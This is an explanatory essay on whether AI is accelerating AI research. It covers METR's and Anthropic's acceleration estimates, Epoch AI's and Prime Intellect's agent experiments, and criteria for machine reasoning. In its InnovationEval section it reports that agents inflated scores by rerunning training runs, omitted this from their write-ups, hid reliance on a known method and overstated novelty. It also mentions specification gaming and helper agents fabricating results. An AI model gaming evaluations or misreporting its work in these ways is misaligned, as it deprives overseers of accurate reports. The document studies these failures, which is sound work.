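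Thomas Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic, based on code output in the second quarter, was 2.5. By Greenblatt's rule, that makes research about 1.7 times as fast and, in the example company, raises overall progress to about 1.4 times the old pace. Uplift would have had to quadruple in about half a year to reach Cotra's figure. Otherwise, either Kwa's estimate was too low or something besides AI contributed more to the doubling than METR thinks. Uplift could have risen that fast, since Anthropic's internal models improved a lot over those months. But Cotra's figure is the uplift needed for AI to have doubled progress, so it isn't evidence that AI did.

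### Extrapolating the acceleration

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. As a simplified example, Anthropic has just made about two years' worth of progress in twelve months. If the next two years' worth took six months, the two years' worth after that took three, and so on, any number of these rounds would fit within the next twelve months.

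The halving is an assumption, though, and a single doubling of pace is not evidence for it. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing two straight lines. Compounding would make the second line curve upwards, but a year of data from one company is not enough to distinguish a curve from a line. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's public scores are roughly linear on both sides of the break, which suggests a single change of pace, although those scores are sparse and noisy.

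Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR looked for anything that might stop further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious bottleneck. That counts against the view that a shortage of compute or data is about to end the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The lack of an obvious bottleneck also doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might come soon.

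Other extrapolations give later dates. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal figures on how much research Claude does. If the trend holds, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This is also a forecast of automation, not superintelligence, and it assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than what AI already does. Cotra's forecast shows how soon compounding could matter if it has begun, but the data don't yet show that it has.

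### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's paraphrase of the version that took effect in July 2026, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. The threshold therefore covers acceleration without full automation, a possibility that METR (2026) had found missing from the company's February risk report.

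Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up progress significantly but less than twofold, Brinsa reports. In the confidential version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used one of the leading indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. "Less than 2" is an accurate description of this figure, but METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative, and said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

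METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with its assessment on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low.

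Early in November, Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already had. That reading is reasonable but not certain, because the policy and METR measure different things. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR's baseline includes a period when Anthropic's progress was slow. The policy also covers capabilities overall, while METR's evidence is mostly about well-specified tasks.

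On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in its amended S-1, the registration document for the share sale, that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statement was not based on observations of current models. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company could declare the threshold met without saying that AI had already doubled its pace.

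## Can AI agents invent new AI methods on their own?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether AI can find new ways to train a model, which is hard to judge from METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. In the evaluation, InnovationEval, AI agents had to develop a training method as good as one that human researchers had published after the models' training data ended. The agents fell far short, although in other tests agents have made large improvements to training code.

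### The human method

The agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). SDPO changes what a model learns from a failed attempt.

In the usual reinforcement learning for code and mathematics, a model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt gets a single score, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm, compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training reinforces everything in the two passing attempts with a strength of 0.75 and discourages everything in the six failing ones with a strength of 0.25. If one of the six failed because of a single wrong character, training discourages its correct lines just as much as the mistake. If all eight fail,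 every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

SDPO also uses the error message. Suppose a user wants a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, the model writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n." The same model then rereads its answer with the feedback in view and calculates how likely it would now be to write each piece of it. The training signal for a piece is:

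signal = log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

If the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 80% before the feedback and 10% after it, the signal is log(0.125), or about −2.1. A piece whose probability doesn't change gets a signal of zero. Training moves the model towards the choices it makes with the feedback, so it learns where it went wrong without needing a stronger model as a teacher. If the only feedback is pass or fail, SDPO instead shows the model a successful attempt at the same problem.

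Hübotter and colleagues tested this on competitive programming problems with a model of 8 billion parameters (weights). The model scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO's lead was smaller on science questions and tool use, where it scored 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%.

The main components of SDPO already existed. Researchers had long trained models to imitate the word-by-word probabilities of a stronger model (distillation), and had shown that models can correct their answers after reading feedback. Hübotter and colleagues combined the two by making the model its own teacher. Passing InnovationEval therefore did not require an idea on the scale of the Transformer, and a system that only recombined known methods could in principle have passed.

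### Results without the paper

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, enough to run one AI chip for about four months. The agents had no internet access. They started from a strong existing training method and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. Epoch AI measured each result as a percentage of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, so a method halfway between the two would score 50%.

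Sol was the only agent to improve meaningfully on the starting point, according to Owen and Bye (2026). On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain fell outside what the task allowed. At similar training times, the legitimate part achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from earlier methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method achieved 2%, which is effectively nothing.

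Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training involves chance, so runs of the same method score slightly differently, and an agent that reports the best of many will seem to have made progress. Suppose a useless method scores the same as the starting point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the starting point. If SDPO's true gain were 5 points, the useless method would appear to achieve 30% of it.

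The agents' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also described their methods in detail as if they were new and useful, and gave little credit to the earlier work that their reasoning had drawn on. Owen and Bye think it is unclear whether the agents were cheating deliberately or were confused. Either way, a company would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

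The result is weaker evidence of people's advantage over AI than it looks from the percentages, because Epoch AI compared the agents with a method that worked. Many human attempts to improve training fail and are never published, and a human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might have failed too. SDPO's gain also depends on the task. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested a version of SDPO on writing fast code for AI chips, and it scored 26.3% with the detailed feedback and 30.4% without.

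### Recall and execution

Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI tested two of them and separately gave Fable 5 the paper to read. The three conditions require different abilities.

| What the model knew | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about SDPO (GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5) | Invent a method and make it work | 15% and 2% of SDPO's gain |
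| Probably remembered the paper (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1) | Recall the method and make it work | Astra scored highest of all, but below SDPO |
| Had the paper's text (Fable 5) | Make the method work | Below SDPO |

Astra built its method from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It searched the starting code for that name but never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work. Without this search, Astra's result might have been mistaken for an invention, which is why the date of a model's training data matters so much in a test like this. Fable 5.1 also began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. It presented another change as its main innovation, though that change had contributed little to its score.

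These results make the failures in the first condition harder to interpret. If Fable 5 couldn't match SDPO even when given the instructions, it could also have thought of something similar there, implemented it badly and dropped it. Its 2% therefore reflects both invention and execution. Comparing Sol with Astra doesn't separate the two either, because Astra is a stronger model and also knew the answer.

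AI agents have had trouble executing ideas for some time. Zhao and colleagues found in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that earlier reasoning models struggled to reproduce known improvements to a small training script, even with detailed hints. Models have since become much better at working on that kind of script.

### Searching against a fixed score

Agents do best when they can make many small changes and a program can score each one. AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best. Google reported improvements on mathematical and computing problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several later systems that also rely on automatic scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine searches among coding agents that modify their own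 code, and keeps agents according to their scores on SWE-bench and another coding test. AIDE2 changes the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop and keeps the changes that do better on separate benchmarks. In Autoresearch, a simpler system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, runs it and checks whether the result has improved.

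AI does improve AI in these systems, but people choose how the results are scored, and some parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search never change.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, compares many models at this kind of work. The company entered them in the nanoGPT optimiser speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a given level of prediction error in as few steps as possible. Entrants mainly change the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights at each step. In a first attempt in May, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 training runs. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

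By August, the human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect ran 18 models in 153 separate runs, each on eight chips and without internet access, from a starting point of 3,290 steps. Reaching 2,945 steps would have closed half the gap to the human record. The table shows the best run for some of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
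| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could easily be due to chance, as could the order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 at the end. The gap between the best models and GPT-5.5 is too large to be due to chance.

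Rerunning an experiment in the hope of a lucky result helped agents much less here than in InnovationEval. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times from random starting points it couldn't change, and the average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect added such rules because earlier agents had abused the number of runs. An AI monitor checked the runs every hour and found no cheating in hundreds of reports. The rules probably explain the difference from InnovationEval more than the models do, since Fable 5 and Sol took part in both.

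The models mostly found the same ideas, but the stronger models ran better experiments. Weak models rejected a whole family of methods after one unlucky run, or mistook their own bugs for proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful change because of its own scaling errors. Strong models repeated borderline experiments, removed components that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped together. In 42 of about 100 runs, the models discovered a source of random variation that Prime Intellect had deliberately left out of its instructions, and several redesigned their experiments around it.

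No run produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published ones, so the contest, unlike InnovationEval, doesn't separate invention from recall. Prime Intellect was surprised at how little was new, because the models seemed to understand the mathematics well. It couldn't tell whether the contest or the models were responsible.

A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a similar result in image recognition. The models had to speed up a training script that already ran in 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. According to the title, Fable achieved the best result but also engaged in "specification gaming", which means satisfying the wording of a goal but not its purpose.

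The compute needed per trial explains Fable 5's 82% in the speedrun and 2% in InnovationEval better than whether the task was checkable, since both tasks had a fixed score. In May, Prime Intellect's agents used about 1.4 GPU-hours per training run, so 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for over 2,000 runs. Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions took four chips about six hours each, or 24 GPU-hours, so the same 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for 125. An agent with 125 trials has to be more selective than one with 2,000, which can try changes almost at random. The speedrun also rewards many small gains that add up, and it counts steps, so it doesn't penalize changes that make each step slower. Sol's result in InnovationEval fell sharply once Epoch AI took training time into account.

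### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues replaced the fixed score with human review. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model time for each question, additional computing for experiments and full internet access.

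The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

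The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. They found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents abandoned those ideas after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on data detection tried six approaches and gave up on all six within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of this kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts are little evidence that all other approaches would fail.

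Criticism didn't help the agents much. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems the human experts later found. An agent's own reviewer never accepted its paper. But the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should have redesigned the experiments or started again. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and ignored instructions about how long to explore and how many pages to write.

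Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The remedy depends on which it is. An agent that has no better ideas needs a better model, but one that stops exploring too soon might need only better software around it, or training on longer projects. They repeated the table-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the failures recurred. Sol found a more realistic dataset, but used up its model budget in just over two days.

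The agents reported failures honestly and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, avoiding one fault that Epoch AI found. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case. The agents may have reported honestly because they could finish with a paper reporting a negative result, whereas InnovationEval's agents needed a higher score.

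Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They had also answered the questions themselves, which could have prejudiced them against other approaches. But their criticisms are specific enough that bias alone probably doesn't explain the low scores. The agents had only six days, while the human authors spent months, but more time would probably not have helped agents that left their budgets unused. The tests also left out the strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That limit may also have lowered Fable 5's score in InnovationEval, though the model still won Prime Intellect's contest.

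### How much does open-ended research matter?

Two members of Kirgis's team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they expect AI to keep making fast progress where a program can check the result, as with making existing systems more efficient. They don't expect this to lead to broad self-improvement, partly because of Amdahl's law. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they had a known position in this debate before they ran the experiment, and that nobody yet knows how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research.

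One reply is that such gaps have closed quickly before. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, collects examples in *Automating AI Research*. On CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of data-science competitions, it rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. In PostTrainBench, agents fine-tune small models, and by spring 2026 their versions scored about half as high as the companies' own. Clark sees an over 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

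But programs can score all three of those benchmarks, so they show how fast AI is improving only at work that can be scored automatically. Kirgis's experiment is better evidence for Clark on this point, because experts who expected the agents to fail at the engineering were wrong. AI has also solved famous mathematical problems since Clark wrote, though computers can check many of those proofs. Open-ended research has no comparable series of results over time. Kirgis and colleagues' early runs, without extended reasoning, produced much worse papers than the final runs. This suggests that ordinary improvements raise quality, but a comparison between rejected papers is weak evidence of a trend.

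Clark also replies that AI may not need radical ideas to automate its own development, because agents increasingly do the routine engineering behind most progress. Clark accepts that progress would be slower without new insights.

The speedrun gives a rough sense of how much slower. Going from 3,290 steps to 2,726 is a compute multiplier of about 1.2, if each step uses the same amount of compute. Matching the fourfold yearly gain Amodei attributes to human-led research would take more than seven such improvements a year, and they would all have to work on large models and combine without overlapping. Ideas from the speedrun do sometimes work on large models. Developers have used a version of Muon, an optimiser that came out of it, to train models as large as Kimi K2. SDPO, by contrast, was a single change that cut the attempts needed on one programming benchmark to a quarter, although only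 for one stage of training and on a small model. Optimisation alone could therefore speed up progress considerably, especially with thousands of agents working at once, but only if the agents kept finding gains after the easy ones had gone.

Some open-ended work might also become checkable. If an AI reviewer could judge research reliably, developers could use its verdicts as the score in reinforcement learning, and agents could practise research as they now practise coding. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility because the agents' own reviewers consistently rejected the two papers that the human experts rejected. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as often.

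## What would count as reasoning rather than reproducing patterns?

The best entries in Prime Intellect's speedrun all resembled published methods. People who agree on that can still disagree about whether the models reasoned, often because they apply different criteria. Some look at whether a system succeeds on new cases, and others at the steps that led to its answer. Others consider how much training it needed, or whether its words are connected to anything outside text.

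### Success on new cases

The simplest criterion is behavioural: a system reasons if it responds sensibly to any new question. People judge each other this way, without inspecting anyone's brain. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber compares this to judging whether someone is fluent in Italian. Someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency, because speaking that way is what fluency means.

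The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that converses sensibly without thinking. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. Similarly, a person could play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board.

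Nobody could build this machine. By Block's rough estimate, it would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. But Block thinks the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work, since a definition of intelligence has to hold in imaginary cases too.

Shieber accepts the logic but calculates how soon such a machine would fail. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of plausible questions. On a generous estimate, the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, or about 2⁶⁷⁰. A table that large would cover only about 670 characters, less than a minute of speech. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also accounts for the time signals take to cross such a large memory. This lowers the maximum to about 27 seconds, or 18 under a stricter physical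 limit on storage.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds about 2⁴⁴ bits, too few to store even one bit for every plausible question longer than about 44 characters, or nine words, so it can't be answering long questions from a complete table. It could still combine a partial table with shortcuts. Block suggests such a hybrid, with a modest store of conversations and some tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Sceptics about today's models usually suspect something similar.

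A large enough random test would expose a hybrid that can answer only some questions. If a system can answer at most half of all possible questions, Shieber calculates that its chance of answering at least 75% of k randomly chosen questions is below e^(−k/16). That limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

This works only if the questions are random. If a developer has prepared the system for them, the results don't show how it would do on others, which is the same problem as with a contaminated benchmark. And no one can randomly sample the research problems of the next decade. Success on new cases is therefore strong evidence about the kinds of question the examiner sampled, and weaker evidence about other kinds.

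Block also argues that anyone who excludes the lookup machine because of its size concedes that behaviour alone isn't enough to define reasoning, since a storage limit is a condition on how the system produces its answers. That seems correct, but it weakens behavioural tests only a little, because they are still the main evidence about that process.

### Steps that follow the problem's structure

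If process matters, a correct answer counts as reasoning only when it comes from steps that depend on how the parts of the problem fit together. This criterion is attractive because such steps should work on any problem with the same structure, which gives a reason to trust the system on untested cases.

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic argument about structure in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were criticising connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple connected units and led to today's neural networks. They pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book could learn one sentence without the other, but real speakers don't have such gaps. They called this property systematicity and explained it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts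 that the mind can rearrange.

Inference is systematic too. Anyone who can work out that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also do it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". A system that manipulates symbols can make both inferences with a single rule that takes a name out of a list of any length. Nothing in a network's basic design prevents it from learning the first inference without the second.

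Connectionists objected early on. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that researchers had already tried to build networks with structured representations. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the challenge as a dilemma: networks either can't reproduce systematic behaviour or do so by implementing a symbolic system. The second possibility would be awkward for connectionism as a theory of the mind, but it wouldn't count against reasoning in an AI model, because a model that had built a symbolic system out of its weights would meet the process criterion.

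Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, think that modern networks combine ideas about as well as people do when both are judged by the same standards, partly because people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Much of the argument is about a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained in 2023 to learn small invented languages from a few examples. Some words in these languages stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. Lake and Baroni said the network had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

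Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the network on 100 new phrases, changing which words stood for which colours. It was always right on 51 of the phrases and always wrong on 25. It could learn a word meaning "repeat" for any number of repetitions from two to eight, the range in its training, but not for nine or even for one. When they trained a new version without any rules that produced four discs, it couldn't reliably learn such rules, although its training included rules that produced three and five.

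The network was small and trained for a single task, so its failures are weak evidence about frontier models. But Goodale and Mascarenhas's other argument applies to models of any size. A speaker could use a four-sentence language perfectly by memorising a list of its sentences, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and never just three. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted that explanation, and good behaviour doesn't provide it. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) takes the middle position that networks can be systematic, but only with difficulty, so some failures are to be expected.

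It is hard to say which processes should qualify. Block admits he cannot say what the lookup machine lacks beyond a certain "richness" of information processing. He also imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. A requirement of explicit logical rules might exclude the Martians and perhaps people too, but a pocket calculator would qualify if the steps only had to follow the problem's structure. Applying the criterion also requires looking inside the system, which is difficult with a large network.

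### Skill for the amount of experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) looks at how a system acquired its skill, because developers can produce skill at almost any task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. He gives the example of a table that answers each new situation by looking up the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited data it could master any video game, yet its ability to generalise would never improve. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, however, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

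Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, its score is the average, over a range of tasks, of:

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the solution the system has to find for itself. It is the length of the shortest program that turns the best solution for the training cases into a solution for the test cases, divided by the length of the shortest program that produces the test solution from scratch. A value near 0 means training supplied almost all of the test solution, and a value near 1 means it hardly helped.

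*On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows that the formula's value depends on the programming language. If the two lengths are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. Another language could add a million to both, and the same task would have a difficulty of almost 1. No program can calculate these lengths in general, or even approximate them within a fixed error. Gurevich thinks the mathematics is better treated as inspiration than taken literally. Chollet does not present the definition as the only correct one. He used it mainly to design ARC, a benchmark that gives the test-taker a few examples of each new puzzle.

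A bigger difficulty for language models is deciding what counts as experience. Griffiths and colleagues put a person's exposure to language at 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions. By that measure, the models are at least ten thousand times less efficient. But a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. If the earlier training counts as prior knowledge, like what people inherit from evolution, the model learns the new task from very little experience. Chollet's formula also penalises prior knowledge, so the training still counts against the model, but comparing trillions of words with the results of evolution is largely guesswork.

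Efficient learning is also different from reasoning. A mathematician who took thirty years to master a field still reasons when proving a theorem in it. Efficiency may still be the most useful of the criteria as a guide to AI research, because few experiments are as easy to repeat as those in the speedrun.

### Words and what they refer to

The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that such a model combines words according to how often they appeared together in its training data, without reference to their meaning. In their view, the output seems meaningful because readers are used to looking for a speaker's intentions.

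Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the underlying argument a year earlier. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a very clever octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the people. Then the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would be no help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

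Critics, including Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill in 2022, reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. This fits the fact that people understand words for things that don't exist. People also talk about historical figures they know only from books, relying on other speakers for the connection to the real person, and a model trained on those speakers' writing might do the same. The octopus's failure is also an assumption, since enough messages about sticks, ropes and animals might contain the information it needs.

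The argument also fits today's systems less well than those of 2021. Many models now train on images, and coding agents run programs and receive the output. Bender and Koller left open the possibility that machines could understand language, and allowed that data connecting words to something else could provide some meaning. An agent that changes a training script and measures the result has a connection to what it is describing, at least in that narrow setting.

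A model without any such connection might still reason. Given that all wugs are daxes and that this is a wug, anyone can conclude that it is a dax without knowing what the words mean. Grounding matters more for noticing that a premise is false or that an experiment has measured the wrong thing. Failing to notice such errors is a serious weakness in a researcher, but it is different from failing to draw the right conclusion from what is given.

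### Are reasoning and pattern reproduction opposites?

People depend on familiar patterns too. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" as valid because its conclusion is true, but replacing "roses" with "dogs" shows that the argument is invalid. Psychologists call the influence of an argument's content on judgments of its validity a content effect.

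Another example is a puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards describe four customers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, though the logic is the same.

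Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and their co-authors gave language models and people problems of both kinds, along with simpler inferences. Models and people both tended to do better when the content fitted what they already believed or knew. Griffiths and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that sensitivity to content distinguishes models from people. Similar errors don't prove that the underlying processes are similar, but if an error caused by unfamiliar content proved that a model wasn't reasoning, it would prove the same about most people.

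Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish what people know from how well they use it on a given occasion, and note that more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper often improves performance. On this view, someone who chooses the wrong card in the Wason selection task has the ability to reason but failed to apply it. The distinction is reasonable, but a fair comparison has to apply it to models too. If a model fails when it must answer at once but succeeds when it can write out its working, the first result was a poor measure of its ability.

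Contrasting reasoning with reproducing patterns also confuses how a system learned something with what it now does. A child can learn column addition from worked examples and then add numbers that nobody has added before. Griffiths and colleagues think neural networks can learn rule-like behaviour from data in much the same way, especially since much of that data, including code and mathematics, comes from people using symbolic systems. The fact that a model learned from patterns is therefore not evidence that it doesn't reason.

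These points suggest that reasoning is a matter of degree, as Chollet says of general intelligence. A method that still works when the names in a problem change is closer to reasoning than one that doesn't, and a method that still works when the problem's logic changes is closer still. The objection is that a table that looks up the nearest stored answer also handles small changes, so it too would reason a little, and "genuine" reasoning would have no meaning. Developers could also extend the table's range by adding entries, without changing how it works.

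The objection is correct that range alone is a bad measure. On a graded view, researchers have to find out how far a method works beyond the data behind it and what kinds of change break it. They can investigate both, and the answers are more useful than a yes or no for predicting what an AI will do when it does research. The graded view gives up Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a systematic mind differs in kind from an unsystematic one. If they are right, there is a threshold on the scale, and a model that has crossed it deserves much more trust on new problems than one just below it.

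### One disguised problem under all four criteria

In a standard textbook exercise, students are given the accuracy of a medical test and must work out how likely a patient who tests positive is to be ill. Suppose someone disguises it as a question about AI research. One training run in 100 has a certain bug, and a monitor flags 90% of the runs with the bug and 5% of the rest. What share of the flagged runs have the bug? Among 10,000 runs, 100 have the bug, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. So 90 of the 585 flagged runs, or about 15%, have the bug.

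Suppose a text-only model solves 97 out of 100 such disguised problems, with new stories and numbers that an examiner chose at random. By the behavioural criterion, the model can reason about problems of this type.

Suppose researchers find that the model puts the three percentages into a formula it learned from the medical exercises. Like the formula for filling a tank, this one works until the question changes. When the researchers ask what share of the *unflagged* runs have the bug, the model uses the same formula and again gives 15%, but the correct answer is 10/9,415, or about 0.1%. A system that understood how the groups of runs fit together could answer both questions, so the model fails on systematicity. A broader behavioural test would also have revealed this, but only if the examiner had thought to include the second question.

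Efficiency depends on how many examples the model learned from. If it needed 50,000 medical exercises to learn the formula, its score of 97 is less impressive than a student's score of 80 after three worked examples. If it had seen only three examples, it would do well on efficiency but still get the unflagged runs wrong.

On a strict view of grounding, the model fails because it has never had contact with a training run. A critic would say that the problem is about proportions, and that the model only needs to know how they relate to each other. An agent that could inspect 10,000 real runs and count the bugs among the flagged ones would meet even the strict standard, and would get about the right answer without working anything out.

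## Do models still succeed when familiar problems are changed?

Researchers have run perturbation tests on many real models, changing familiar problems much as the question about the unflagged runs changed the monitoring example. But most of these changes affect more than one thing, so a lower score can have several causes.

### Altered rules and unlikely answers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that models did well on. In one, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which works like ordinary addition except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81, because the 5 and 6 make one nine with two left over. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitars with retuned strings.

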